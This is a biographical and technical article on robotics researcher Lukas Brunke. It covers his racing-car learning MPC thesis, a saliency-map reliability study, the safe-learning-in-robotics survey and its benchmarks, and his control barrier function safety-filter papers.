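# Lukas Brunke: career and research on safe robot learning

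## Education, early work and the doctorate in Toronto and Munich

Lukas Brunke is a robotics researcher who works on safe robot decision-making. He studies how to keep a robot within its safety limits when its controller comes partly from data, or when the mathematical model of the robot is uncertain. He has done his doctoral research in Angela Schoellig's Learning Systems and Robotics Lab, which has sites at the University of Toronto and the Technical University of Munich. Before that, he studied mechatronics in Hamburg, programmed small race cars at the University of California, Berkeley, and tested image-recognition methods at Volkswagen.

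### The vocabulary of safe robot learning

As a master's student, Brunke used a toy-sized race car on an indoor track. Ten times a second, a policy, or controller, turns such a car's measured position, heading and speed into a steering angle and a motor command. Constraints are limits the car must respect, such as staying between the edges of the track and turning its front wheels no more than about 23 degrees to either side.

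Reinforcement learning and learning-based control both use data to improve such a policy. In reinforcement learning, the car receives rewards for fast progress and adjusts its policy by trial and error to collect more. This requires no equations for the car, but in its basic form the car has to crash to learn about crashes. Learning-based control starts from a model, meaning equations that predict how the car will move, and uses recorded driving to correct errors in the model, such as in the grip of the tyres. Properties of this kind of controller are easier to prove, but the proof holds only while the model's real error stays within the assumed bounds.

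Model predictive control (MPC) is a common way to use a model. The controller plans the next second or so of driving, choosing the commands that best serve the goal without breaking a constraint. It sends only the first command to the motors, then measures and plans again, which corrects small errors. However, a one-second plan can look safe and still leave the car going too fast for a corner just beyond it.

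A safety filter checks the commands a policy sends to a robot and, when a command would break a constraint, changes it as little as possible. Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) designed one for a race car in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*. The commands can come from any policy, including an unsafe one. The filter uses model predictive control (MPC) to certify that a command will keep the car within the track boundaries, and replaces the command if it can't. How well such a filter works depends on the accuracy of its model, and much of Brunke's doctoral work starts from this limitation.

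### Hamburg, Berkeley and Volkswagen

Brunke holds an M.Sc. in mechatronics from Hamburg University of Technology, according to the Learning Systems and Robotics Lab's *Team* page. *Lukas Brunke*, his profile on The Org, a website of company organisation charts, also lists study abroad in electrical and mechanical engineering, a stay at Berkeley as a visiting student researcher, and internships at Volkswagen AG's research department for automated driving, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and Volkswagen Group of America. The profile gives no dates for the Berkeley stay or the internships. His papers confirm Berkeley and Volkswagen Group of America, but the profile is the only source for the other two internships.

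The Berkeley stay produced his master's thesis, dated July 2018. Robert Seifried and Herbert Werner supervised it in Hamburg, Francesco Borrelli and Ugo Rosolia at Berkeley. Brunke (2020), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Competitive Autonomous Racing*, took a method that Rosolia and Borrelli had developed for a single car and extended it to two cars racing each other. (The year is that of the online posting.)

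Their method, learning MPC, deals with the weak spot at the end of the plan by using earlier laps. The controller stores every state (position, heading, speeds) that the car passed through on laps it completed. Since the car has already driven from each of those states to the finish line, a plan that ends in one of them does not end in a trap. On lap $j$ the controller solves

$$\min_{u_t,\dots,u_{t+N-1}} \; \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} h(x_k,u_k) \;+\; Q^{\,j-1}(x_{t+N}) \quad \text{with} \quad x_{t+N}\in \mathcal{SS}^{\,j-1},$$

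where $x$ is the state, $u$ the command and $N$ the length of the plan, ten steps of a tenth of a second in the thesis. The cost $h$ is 1 for every step before the finish line and 0 after it, so the sum counts time. $\mathcal{SS}^{\,j-1}$ is the set of stored states, and $Q^{\,j-1}$ is the smallest number of steps in which the car has ever got from the plan's last state to the line. Rosolia and Borrelli had proved that, under the assumptions of their theory, lap time never rises from one lap to the next, and a car that kept its constraints on one lap keeps them on the following one.

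A car that learns alone on the track under this controller settles into one locally fastest line and stores few states away from it. When the car leaves that line to overtake, it has few stored states at which a plan can end. Brunke therefore ran the learning three times for each car, starting from slow laps along the centre, the inside and the outside of the track, and pooled the stored states. During the race, the controller picks the side of the opponent that has room and keeps only the stored states on that side. The resulting set of end points is convex, meaning it has no holes or dents, so the solver can search it fast enough for real-time driving. A further term in the controller's objective rewards being ahead.

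Each car also needs to know what its rival will do. A game-theoretic solution would be a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans from which neither car gains by changing only its own, but computing one takes too long during a race. Brunke had the cars send each other their plans, and each optimised its own against the other's most recent one. He acknowledges in the thesis that real competitors do not share their plans, and leaves predicting the opponent to future work.

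The simulated race took place on an L-shaped track 19.6 metres long and one metre wide. The two cars' best practice laps took 8.6 and 8.8 seconds, so they seldom met, and Brunke capped one car's speed at about 1.5 metres per second. The faster car then overtook repeatedly, on the left and on the right. It also avoided some collisions by driving off the track. It could do this because Brunke had made the track edge a soft constraint, which the controller can violate for a penalty, to ensure that the solver always returned an answer. As a result, the program lost the theoretical guarantee that the cars would stay on the track, and such a loss matters much more in a robot that works near people.

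In hardware tests on a 16-metre oval in a Berkeley seminar room, one-tenth-scale cars learned to lap faster when driving alone, and in one set of runs the speed levelled off at around lap 25. The trials with both cars on the track failed, so the overtaking method is supported only by simulation. Brunke attributed the failure mainly to poor position estimates. The indoor positioning system gave 12 readings a second for one car but only six each for two, while the controller issued ten commands a second. Readings sometimes jumped, and the wireless network lost data. The controller also used the position estimates to correct its model of the car as it drove, so bad estimates made the model worse too. Brunke could not separate these causes because he had no independent measurement of the cars' true positions.

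Xue, Zhu and colleagues, including Borrelli, developed the single-car method further in *Learning Model Predictive Control with Error Dynamics Regression for Autonomous Racing* (2023). They ran their version on a full-scale race car at a road course in Indiana. Brunke's controller had learned the car's changes in speed and turning rate directly from data. Xue and colleagues kept a physics model and learned only its error, and they reported that their controller performed better with scarce data and imperfect tuning.

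At Volkswagen Group of America in Belmont, California, Brunke studied whether engineers can trust saliency maps. These pictures are meant to explain an image classifier's answer by highlighting the parts of a photograph that matter to it. RISE, a popular method for making them, hides random parts of the photograph thousands of times and records how the classifier's confidence changes. It doesn't require access to the network's internals, which suits a car maker that has to check a supplier's software.

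In *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) ran RISE three times on each photograph with fresh random masks. A reliable method should give nearly the same map each time. They used 32,768 masks per run, about four times as many as in the original RISE experiments on the same network, but the maps agreed for only 389 of 1,000 randomly chosen photographs. A picture of several goldfish suggests one reason. When a mask hides half the image, at least one goldfish is almost always still visible, so the network's confidence barely changes and RISE gets little information from the mask. When the masks hid about nine-tenths of the image, the maps for that picture converged.

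The choice of filling for the hidden parts also mattered. The map for a bird highlighted its left wing under one supposedly neutral filling and its feet under another. The filling also affected a standard test for ranking saliency methods, which covers pixels in order of claimed importance and measures how much the confidence falls. Changing the filling from a blurred copy of the photograph to a constant colour could reverse which of two methods ranked higher. Brunke and colleagues advised against using the existing methods in practice. The figure of 389 comes from a single network, ResNet-50, and depends on a cut-off for "agreement" that they chose from a histogram and a check by eye. The reversed rankings are the more damaging result, and they do not depend on that cut-off.

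### Toronto, and the lab's move to Munich

According to The Org, Brunke began research at Toronto in September 2020. The same profile lists him, without dates, as a research intern at the Vector Institute, an artificial-intelligence institute in Toronto, and at Waabi, a Toronto self-driving vehicle company. Schoellig had been on the Toronto faculty since finishing her doctorate at ETH Zurich in 2013 and also worked at the Vector Institute.

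Two months after Brunke started, the Technical University of Munich announced that his supervisor, Angela Schoellig, had won an Alexander von Humboldt professorship, Germany's best-endowed research prize (*Angela Schoellig named Humboldt Professor for AI 2021*, 17 November 2020). She took up the Munich post in April 2022, according to the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation. Her chair there, endowed by the chipmaker Infineon, has "Safety, Performance and Reliability" in its title.

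The group, named the Dynamic Systems Lab at the time of the announcement, now calls itself the Learning Systems and Robotics Lab and lists both universities as its home. It gives no date for the name change. Descriptions of Schoellig's Toronto post conflict. A biography on the lab's website describes her associate professorship there as a past position, while the lab's *People* page still listed it as current in December 2025.

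After the move, Brunke worked at several institutions while pursuing one degree. The Learning Systems and Robotics Lab describes him on that page as a PhD candidate at Toronto and a researcher at both the Technical University of Munich and the Vector Institute. His student co-authors on the journal and conference papers of 2021 and 2022 came from Toronto. The move also led him to write with Munich students from 2024. One of them was Ralf Römer, whose 2023 master's thesis dealt with how often a controller should update its commands. Römer, Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig published a conference paper on the same question in 2024.

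### Collaborators

dblp's *Lukas Brunke* page, part of a bibliography of computer science, listed 13 journal and conference papers when dblp last updated it in May 2025. Brunke is first author of eight. Schoellig is an author of every one except the Volkswagen paper. The table gives everyone who shares at least two of the 13 with him.

| Collaborator | Role | Joint papers |
|---|---|---|
| Angela Schoellig | Head of the lab and Brunke's supervisor | 12 |
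| SiQi Zhou | Doctorate at Toronto in 2022, then senior scientist in Munich; now assistant professor at Simon Fraser University | 10 |
| Jacopo Panerati | Postdoctoral fellow until 2022, working on safe learning and simulation | 3 |
| Melissa Greeff | Doctoral student until 2022, working on fast drone flight | 2 |
| Adam Hall | Doctoral student at Toronto | 2 |
| Zhaocong (Justin) Yuan | Master's student until 2022, working on benchmarks | 2 |
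| Federico Pizarro Bejarano | Doctoral student at Toronto, working on safety checks for reinforcement learning | 2 |
| Mingxuan Che | Student in the Munich group, later a doctoral exchange student | 2 |
| Ralf Römer | Doctoral student in Munich | 2 |

Zhou is Brunke's closest collaborator after Schoellig. She co-wrote most of the mathematical papers on safety filters. She also co-wrote the robot-arm work on semantic constraints, which are limits that depend on what the objects around a robot are. Pizarro Bejarano was first author and Brunke second author on the two papers from the lab that Zhou did not co-write. Panerati, Greeff, Hall and Yuan worked with Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig on a 2022 survey of safe learning in robotics and its accompanying benchmark software.

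A later bibliography, also titled *Lukas Brunke*, lists the same 13 papers plus two preprints from August and September 2025. One applies iterative learning MPC to drone racing, a return to the subject of his master's thesis. The other is about robots that search for objects in rooms where things get moved.

### Present position

In June 2026 the Learning Systems and Robotics Lab listed Brunke among its doctoral students, with the topic "Safe learning-based control under uncertainties". In September the chair's page at the Technical University of Munich did not list him among its current or former doctoral students. His absence is weak evidence that his status had changed, because seven other doctoral students from the June list, including Hall and Pizarro Bejarano, are also missing from the Munich page. Neither list gives a thesis title, a defence date or a new post for him. His profile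 on The Org lists a Toronto doctorate among his qualifications but also calls him a PhD student.

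## The survey of safe learning in robotics and the shared benchmarks

Eleven months after Brunke began research at Toronto, he and six colleagues in Schoellig's lab submitted a survey of the field. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke et al., 2021) reviewed recent methods for keeping a robot safe while it learns. The *Annual Review of Control, Robotics, and Autonomous Systems* published it in 2022. Brunke is listed first but shares equal credit with Melissa Greeff, Adam Hall, Zhaocong Yuan and SiQi Zhou. The other two authors are Jacopo Panerati and Schoellig.

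They wrote for both control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers, who work on the same problem but use different terminology. Recent surveys of safe learning had covered one field or the other. The authors estimated that the literature on safe reinforcement learning had grown from tens of publications to over a thousand since its last major review in 2015.

### A common problem and three levels of safety

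The survey puts both approaches into one problem. At time step $k$ the robot is in a state $x_k$, receives a command $u_k$ and moves to its next state:

$$x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad f_k = \bar f_k + \hat f_k.$$

Here $w_k$ stands for random disturbances such as gusts of wind, $\bar f$ is the part of the model that engineers know beforehand, and $\hat f$ is the part to be learned from data. A cost $J$ measures how badly the robot does its task, and each constraint function $c^j$ is zero or negative when the robot respects that constraint. The cost and the constraints also have known and unknown parts. A safe learning method uses the prior knowledge and the data to find a policy that keeps the cost low while respecting the constraints.

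Suppose a drone has to stay below three metres in a room with a slightly higher ceiling. If $z$ is its height, the constraint is $c = z - 3 \le 0$. The known part of the model might be Newton's laws with the mass from the data sheet, and the unknown part might be the effect of a parcel of unknown weight. The protection the constraint gives the drone depends on which of three safety levels the method reaches.

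At Level I, the method only discourages violations. It relaxes the constraint to

$$c_k^j(x_k,u_k,w_k) \le \epsilon_j, \qquad \epsilon_j \ge 0,$$

and adds a penalty to the cost whenever $\epsilon_j$ is above zero. The drone may then rise to 3.1 metres if that saves enough time. Brunke's simulated race cars had left the track under a soft constraint of this kind. Another version limits only the expected total over a run, $E\big[\sum_k c_k^j\big] \le d_j$. If $c$ counts the time steps spent above three metres and $d$ is 2, a drone can fly 99 perfect flights, spend 200 steps too high on the hundredth, and still average an acceptable 2.

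At Level II, the robot meets each constraint with at least a chosen probability $p^j$:

$$\Pr\big(c_k^j(x_k,u_k,w_k) \le 0\big) \ge p^j.$$

This formula applies to each time step separately, so a high value of $p$ can sound safer than it is. If each step is safe with probability 0.99 and the steps are independent, the drone stays below three metres for 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten commands a second, with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. Real steps are not independent, because a gust that lifts the drone at one step also affects the next. Without independence, the formula alone allows any probability from 0 to 0.99 for the whole flight. Guaranteeing 99% safety over 100 steps, whatever the dependence between them, requires a probability of 0.9999 per step. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a later review, avoids this problem by requiring a probability of at least $1-\delta$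 that the robot never enters a failure state during the whole run.

At Level III, the robot always meets the constraint:

$$c_k^j(x_k,u_k,w_k) \le 0 \quad \text{for all steps } k \text{ and all constraints } j.$$

The drone then never passes three metres, provided that the wind and the parcel stay within the bounds its designers assumed.

### Three families of methods

Brunke and colleagues sorted the literature into three families by the prior knowledge each method relies on and where it uses data. They also ran one method from each family in simulation.

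Methods that learn uncertain dynamics correct an initial model with data and typically reach Level II or III. For example, Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger combine model predictive control (MPC) with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every prediction an error bar. The Gaussian process estimates the unknown part of the dynamics from recorded motion, and the controller adds this estimate to the known part. The controller then tightens each constraint by a margin that grows with the error bar. For the drone, the limit of 3 metres might become $3 - 2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the predicted height. The method is designed to reach Level II but can fall short because it has to approximate how uncertainty spreads over the planned motion.

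Brunke and his co-authors tested model predictive control (MPC) with a Gaussian process on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. They set the mass and moment of inertia in the drone's known model to 150% of their true values. An ordinary linear MPC with this model underestimated the drone's response to full thrust and quickly broke a position constraint. The version with a Gaussian process, tuned on 800 samples (80 seconds) of data, respected the constraint and stabilised the drone.

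Methods that encourage safety in reinforcement learning usually start without a model and reach only Level I. Brunke and his coauthors chose the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues. Before the policy is trained, the program learns a linear approximation of how commands affect the constraints. During training, it replaces an apparently unsafe command with the nearest one that the approximation classifies as safe. The safety layer resembles a safety filter, but it doesn't guarantee safety because nobody has bounded the approximation's error.

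The test robot was a cart-pole, a cart that moves along a track to balance an upright pole. The cart's position had a limit. The authors trained three versions of a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO): plain, with a penalty for coming near the limit, and with the safety layer. Each version used more than nine hours of simulated practice. The penalty and the safety layer both led to far fewer violations of the limit than plain PPO. The safety layer did better than the penalty and learned just as fast, but it needed careful tuning.

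Methods that certify a learned policy leave the policy as it is and check or correct its commands, typically at Level II or III. For a safety filter, the survey writes the correction as

$$u_{\text{safe},k} = \arg\min_{u_k}\; \|u_k - u_{\text{learn},k}\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad x_{k+1} \in \Omega_{\text{safe}}$$

for every model error within the assumed bounds. Here $\Omega_{\text{safe}}$ is a set of states in which some policy can keep the robot indefinitely. This set is smaller than the set of states that obey the constraints. A drone at 2.9 metres that is climbing at two metres per second has not broken its limit, but even with its motors off it would coast up another 20 centimetres.

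Brunke and his coauthors tested model predictive safety certification, a method by Wabersich and Zeilinger. It searches for a short plan that starts close to the learned command and ends in a known safe set. The plan stays far enough from the constraints to allow for the largest assumed error, which gives Level III. They used the method to filter the commands of a poorly trained PPO policy on the cart-pole. The policy broke the constraints on its own but stayed within them with the filter, which intervened mostly near the boundary. Control barrier functions, the subject of much of Brunke's later mathematical work, also belong to this family.

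These trials show that each method can work, but they don't show how the families rank, because the methods ran on different robots with different prior knowledge. The authors wrote that they did not mean to show that any approach was better than the others.

### Open problems and later reviews

Brunke and colleagues write that safety guarantees "can only be derived from the assumptions and structure" in the problem statement. They add that such assumptions are difficult to verify before the robot operates, and call for systematic ways to check them with little data.

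The survey lists three further open challenges. Researchers need to cover more kinds of robots, including legged robots, whose motion changes abruptly when a foot touches the ground. They also need to handle imperfect measurements of the robot's state and develop methods that scale beyond toy problems and run fast enough on real machines. The survey also raises the questions of how to define safety when robots interact with people and how several robots can learn safely together.

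The survey leaves out perception, state estimation, planning and multi-robot systems. It assumes the robot can measure its state directly, perhaps with some noise. Leaving out state estimation matters a great deal in practice. Brunke's two-car trials at Berkeley had failed mainly because the cars' position estimates were poor.

Hsu and colleagues cover fewer methods than the survey but more sources of uncertainty. They review only safety filters, roughly a third of the survey's subject, but they include robots that can't observe their state fully and have to reason about a set of states they might be in, or a probability for each. They also show that different filters share the same parts: a monitor that checks the proposed command, a fallback policy that can keep the robot safe, and a rule for intervening. They describe the survey as a review of safe robot control "in the context of reinforcement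 learning", which understates its coverage of control theory. The two reviews agree that a guarantee sets out the conditions under which a system avoids a specified class of failures. Hsu and colleagues are more willing to recommend a level of safety. They accept probabilistic safety for a robot vacuum cleaner but warn that it can miss rare, extreme events in autonomous driving.

In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, a later tutorial with a still narrower scope, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) compare two ways to compute a safe set, control barrier functions and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Reachability calculates, for each state, how far the robot can stay from failure if it acts as well as possible. They concentrate on systems without random disturbances and summarize probabilistic safety and predictive filters only briefly. However, they test competing methods on the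 same two vehicle problems and advise readers which to choose, depending mainly on whether equations for the robot exist and how many numbers describe its state. The survey had called for such comparisons but did not include them.

*CMP* (2026), a paper on controlling robots that move about and handle objects at the same time, cites the survey along with work on safe exploration and control barrier functions. The citation shows that the survey remains a reference for the field, but it is weak evidence that the survey's common problem or safety levels shaped the newer method.

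### A common test bench

Brunke and his co-authors found little consistency in how the surveyed papers tested their methods. Papers on learning dynamics relied heavily on abstract numerical examples. Papers on safe reinforcement learning mostly used simulations, many of which did not represent real robots. Papers on safety certification had the largest share of real-robot experiments. Only a minority of all the papers had public code. The team therefore wanted shared simulations that were easy to adopt, realistic enough to be useful, and suitable for both control and reinforcement learning researchers.

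The same seven people built a shared benchmark, *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021). It extends Gym, OpenAI's standard interface between a learning program and a simulated world. In Gym, the program sends an action and receives an observation and a reward. *safe-control-gym* also gives the program the constraints and the equations of the robot's assumed model. Users can add disturbances to the commands, the measurements or the robot's physical properties, and save the settings so that others can repeat the test.

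The first release had three simulated systems: a cart-pole, a drone that moves only up and down, and a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Each could hold a position or follow a path. The package included classical controllers, several forms of MPC, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, the safety layer, two methods that train against an adversary, and safety filters.

The clearest result is that, on the cart-pole and the planar drone, the controller combining MPC with a Gaussian process reached its best performance with at most a tenth of the data the reinforcement learning algorithms used. Before any training, it already performed about as well as they did after roughly 1,000 seconds of simulated experience. Yuan and colleagues attribute this largely to its reasonable initial model. That model was deliberately wrong, but it is unclear by how much. They describe its parameters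 as "overestimated by 150%", which literally means two and a half times the true values, while the survey gives 150% of the true values for its own drone test.

Constraint violations followed a similar pattern on the cart-pole. The Gaussian process controller and a learned control barrier function needed far less data than PPO with a safety layer to reduce violations, although all three ended at a similar level. In another test, the planar drone's assigned path left the permitted area, so the drone could not follow it and obey the constraints at once. The Gaussian process controller met the constraints at the expense of some tracking accuracy, while PPO with the safety layer had difficulty balancing the two. A policy trained against an adversary that disturbed its commands coped well with noisy commands, but less well with a change in the length of the pole.

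*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that safe-control-gym may suit research on moving policies from simulation to real robots better than two older test suites, Safety Gym and AI safety gridworlds, because safe-control-gym offers a range of realistic disturbances. The review bases this judgement on the suite's features rather than on a transfer test.

### Code release and a remote drone competition

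The lab next measured how often researchers share code. In *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (2023), Zhou, Brunke and colleagues used automated searches to collect papers from 2016 to 2021 at one leading conference in each of three fields: machine learning (NeurIPS), robotics (ICRA) and control (CDC). The share of NeurIPS papers with code rose from 27.6% in 2016 to 69.7% in 2019 and stayed above 60% afterwards. In 2021, the share was only about 5% at ICRA and 2.6% at CDC.

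The size of this gap is uncertain. For NeurIPS, the team searched the papers for links to GitHub, a code-hosting site, and then consulted other databases. For the robotics and control conferences, they relied on each paper's page in a publisher's library. They could check their accuracy only for NeurIPS, where their 2019 figure was 4.7 percentage points below the published one. If they missed more code at the other two conferences, the real gap is smaller than they reported.

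Papers with code also tended to be cited more. Zhou and colleagues call this a positive impact of releasing code, but their data show only a correlation. Well-resourced groups may both release more code and write more widely cited papers. At CDC, 2.6% of roughly 1,100 papers is fewer than 30, too few for a firm comparison. The jump at NeurIPS between 2018 and 2019 is more suggestive, since it coincided with a new checklist that encouraged authors to submit code. A biographical note in the article dates Brunke's positions at Berkeley and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems to 2018, which confirms the Max Planck stay independently of his profile on The Org.

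The article recommended holding more competitions, and the lab had already run one at IROS, a robotics conference, in October 2022. *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes the event. Its authors include Brunke and members of the top three teams. Entrants developed controllers in an extended version of safe-control-gym, and the organisers used them to fly a palm-sized drone in Toronto.

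The drone had to fly through gates in a set order, avoid obstacles and stop at a target. Its controller received a gate's exact position only when the drone came within half a metre. The first four levels were simulated, and ranged from one with perfect knowledge to one in which the drone's mass was uncertain and the course changed between attempts. The fifth was a real flight. At each level, the organisers awarded 20, 10 and 5 points to the three best entries for safe, fast flight. They awarded the same points separately for using little flight data and learning time.

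| Team | Approach | Points for safe, fast flight | Points for data and computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H² (Singapore) | Smooth planned path, replanned near each gate | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Ekuflie (Argentina) | MPC that maximises progress along a path | 65 | 50 | 115 |
| USTC (China) | Planned path, with a neural network to estimate the drone's mass | 60 | 25 | 85 |

H² won without using machine learning. It won because of its efficiency points, and would have come third among these teams if only safe, fast flight had counted. One participant complained that the scoring penalised entrants who spent time learning. In a survey afterwards, participants rated the competition's relevance at 4.5 out of 5 for robotics but only 3.1 for learning. The reported percentages are all multiples of one ninth, so as few as nine people may have responded.

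The real flights showed a problem with the simulator. Ekuflie's controller finished the hardest simulated level in 10 to 11.5 seconds in the team's own tests but took about 21 seconds in the final comparison, where H² took about 11. Teetaert and colleagues explain that the simulator measured computing time but did not limit it, so a slow controller could do well in simulation and then fall behind on a moving drone. They planned to enforce strict time limits in future competitions.

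## Mathematical work on safety filters and where they fail

Between 2021 and 2025, Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig wrote seven mathematical papers on safe control, three of them with a fourth author. Four extend safety guarantees to robots with noisy sensors, inaccurate models or limited motors. The other three show that a common way of building safety filters can fail, and propose fixes. Five of the seven use control barrier functions (CBFs).

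### The control barrier function filter

Let $x$ be the robot's state and $u$ its command. Standard models of drones, wheeled robots and robot arms are affine in the command, which means that they have the form

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u.$$

Here $\dot x$ is the rate at which the state changes, $f(x)$ is the part of that change that happens without any command, and $g(x)$ gives the direction and strength of each command's effect. A CBF $h(x)$ is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. By the chain rule, it changes at the rate

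$$\dot h = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u, \qquad L_f h = \nabla h \cdot f, \quad L_g h = \nabla h \cdot g,$$

where $\nabla h$ is the gradient of $h$, the direction in which $h$ rises fastest. If a policy requests the command $u_{\text{req}}$, the filter sends the motors

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \|u-u_{\text{req}}\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

The function $\alpha$ is zero at zero and strictly increasing, for example $\alpha(h)=2h$. The condition lets $h$ fall quickly far inside the safe set, only slowly near the boundary, and not at all on the boundary, so the robot cannot cross. $h$ is a CBF only if, at every state, at least one possible command meets the condition.

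The filter minimises a squared distance under a constraint that is linear in $u$. This is a quadratic program, which even small onboard computers can solve many times a second. However, the safety proof assumes exact knowledge of the state, an exact model, sufficiently strong motors and a filter that updates continuously, none of which real robots fully meet.

### Noisy measurements

A position sensor does not measure speed, and its readings contain noise. *RLO-MPC* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2021) addresses this problem for a controller rather than a filter. It builds on learning MPC, the method of Brunke's master's thesis, in which each plan ends among states from earlier successful runs. It adds an observer, a program that estimates the robot's state by running a model alongside the robot and correcting the estimate with each measurement. If the noise is bounded, so is the error in the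 estimate, and the controller plans far enough from each constraint to allow for that error.

The theory assumes a known linear model, known bounds on noise and disturbances, and one successful, possibly slow, first run. The first planning problem must also have a solution from every expected starting point. Under these assumptions, Brunke and colleagues proved that the controller always finds a plan, satisfies the constraints and brings the robot to a region around the target whose size depends on the noise. Since runs may start from slightly different estimates, the cost is not guaranteed to fall with each run, but an upper bound on it never rises. In simulation, the controller performed better than one that treated the estimate as exact. The team also tested it on a quadrotor that had to stabilise itself.

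The following year they turned to nonlinear robots controlled by an arbitrary policy. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2022), in *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems*, combined an observer with model predictive safety certification, the filter tested on a cart-pole in the survey. At each step, the new filter computes several bounds on the estimation error and uses the smallest. Its plan must meet the constraints for every state the bound allows. If it finds no such plan, it follows the rest of its last plan, then switches to a backup policy that keeps the robot in a known safe set. The robot therefore meets its constraints at every step (Level III in the survey's terms), provided a first plan exists, the first error bound is correct and disturbances stay within their assumed limits.

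The only test was a simulated weight on a spring with a damper. The filter received position readings with errors of up to 0.01 and had to keep the position between −0.85 and 0.85. A wave-shaped command broke the limit immediately without the filter, but the weight stayed within the limit for all 60 time steps with it. The filter started with the exact state, so the run did not test how it handles a poor first estimate. The method also needs functions that bound how errors grow, which the team computed over a grid of states. This is manageable for the two state variables in this example, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables.

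### Learning the barrier condition during operation

If the model is wrong, the filter computes $\dot h$ with an error $\delta(x,u)$. If this error never exceeds a known bound $\rho$, a conservative filter can keep the robot where $h \ge \rho$ instead of $h \ge 0$, but this may exclude much of the safe set. Learning $\delta$ from data would recover the lost space, but earlier methods did not guarantee safety during learning.

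Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2022), in *Barrier Bayesian Linear Regression*, solved this by restricting what the program can learn. It estimates the error as a weighted sum of functions of $h$:

$$\hat\delta(x,u) = \sum_j w_j\,\phi_j(h(x)) + \sum_i u_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,\phi_j(h(x)), \qquad \phi_j(0)=0.$$

The weights $w$ come from Bayesian linear regression, a statistical method that also gives the uncertainty of its estimate. On the boundary, $h$ is zero, so all the weighted terms are zero and the filter relies entirely on the worst-case allowance $\rho$. Further inside the safe set, the learned estimate can relax the condition. The final command mixes the cautious filter's command with the learned filter's, shifting toward the learned one as its uncertainty falls. Both commands are safe, so Brunke and colleagues could prove that the robot stays in the safe set during learning.

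They tested the method on a simulated pendulum whose policy tried to swing it upright. The safe set was an ellipse of angles and angular velocities that kept the pendulum from going past the top. Without a filter, the pendulum left this set. The pendulum weighed 1 kg, the filter's model assumed 0.96 kg, and the team set $\rho$ conservatively at 0.5. With that bound, the cautious filter gives up half the ellipse's area to account for a 4% error in mass. The learned filter, which used only the last 0.2 seconds of data, let the pendulum reach the boundary without crossing it and performed much like a filter with the correct model.

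The proof requires $\rho$ to be large enough, and the method cannot find a sufficient value by itself. The method also needs exact state measurements, from which it estimates $\dot h$ by comparing successive values. The output-feedback filter handles noisy measurements but does not learn, and neither paper combines the two approaches.

### Limited motors and an uncertain model

A filter can also fail because it relies on more braking than the motors can deliver. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized Control Invariance Conditions for Uncertain Input-Constrained Nonlinear Control Systems*, worked out how to check for this in advance. For each value $c$ of the barrier function, they compute

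$$\underline{\alpha}(c) = -\min_{x:\,h(x)=c}\ \max_{u\in U}\ \dot h(x,u),$$

where $U$ is the set of commands the motors can carry out. The inner part gives the best the motors can do at a state, and the outer part finds the worst state on that level. The filter always has a usable command if $\alpha(c) \ge \underline{\alpha}(c)$ on every level. On the boundary, $\alpha(0)$ is zero by definition. If the motors cannot stop $h$ from falling somewhere on the boundary, no choice of $\alpha$ will help, and the engineer has to look for a smaller safe set.

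Many functions $\alpha$ can pass this check, and a larger one makes the filter intervene less. Brunke and colleagues therefore fit $\alpha$ as closely as possible to the fastest fall in $h$ that the motors could cause at each value of $h$. They do not make it steeper, because a filter that updates in steps can overshoot if the robot approaches the boundary too quickly. The check's computing time grows exponentially with the number of state variables and commands.

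When the robot's dynamics are uncertain, the method learns $\dot h$ from recorded data. An ensemble of neural networks predicts a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. The filter then replaces $\dot h$ with the cautious value $\mu - s\sigma$. The theory assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning that the true $\dot h$ falls below the cautious value with probability at most $\delta$ (in the previous paper, $\delta$ was the model error). If the cautious value can be kept non-negative on the boundary, then at any given instant some command meets the true CBF condition with probability at least $1-\delta$.

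In the experiments $s$ was 3, so Chebyshev's inequality, which applies to any distribution with a finite mean and variance, gives $\delta = 1/9$. Like the survey's Level II, this guarantee covers only a single instant. Over nine updates, the bounds on the probability of failure add up to 1, which guarantees nothing. The bound is pessimistic, since with normally distributed errors the probability of satisfying the constraint at each instant would be about 99.9%. The team left guarantees over a period of time to future work.

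They first tested the check on a simulated pendulum with a known model and torque limited to 15 newton-metres in either direction. The given $h$ was valid only for unlimited torque. The check certified the slightly smaller set $h \ge 0.005$, and the pendulum stayed inside it. With a competing method that adjusts the slope of $\alpha$ during operation, the pendulum left even the larger, uncertified set from some of the same starting points. Adjusting the slope has no effect on the boundary, because $\alpha(h)$ is zero there whatever the slope.

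The second test used a palm-sized Crazyflie drone that could move only vertically. Its policy reduced thrust by 3% of the drone's weight, which sent it into the floor when no filter was used. With a filter based on a simple linear model, the drone still left the safe set. Adding five neural networks to correct that model kept it strictly inside. The motors could make $h$ rise on every level, so the thrust limits did not restrict the choice of $\alpha$. The flight therefore supports the learned correction more than the method for limited motors.

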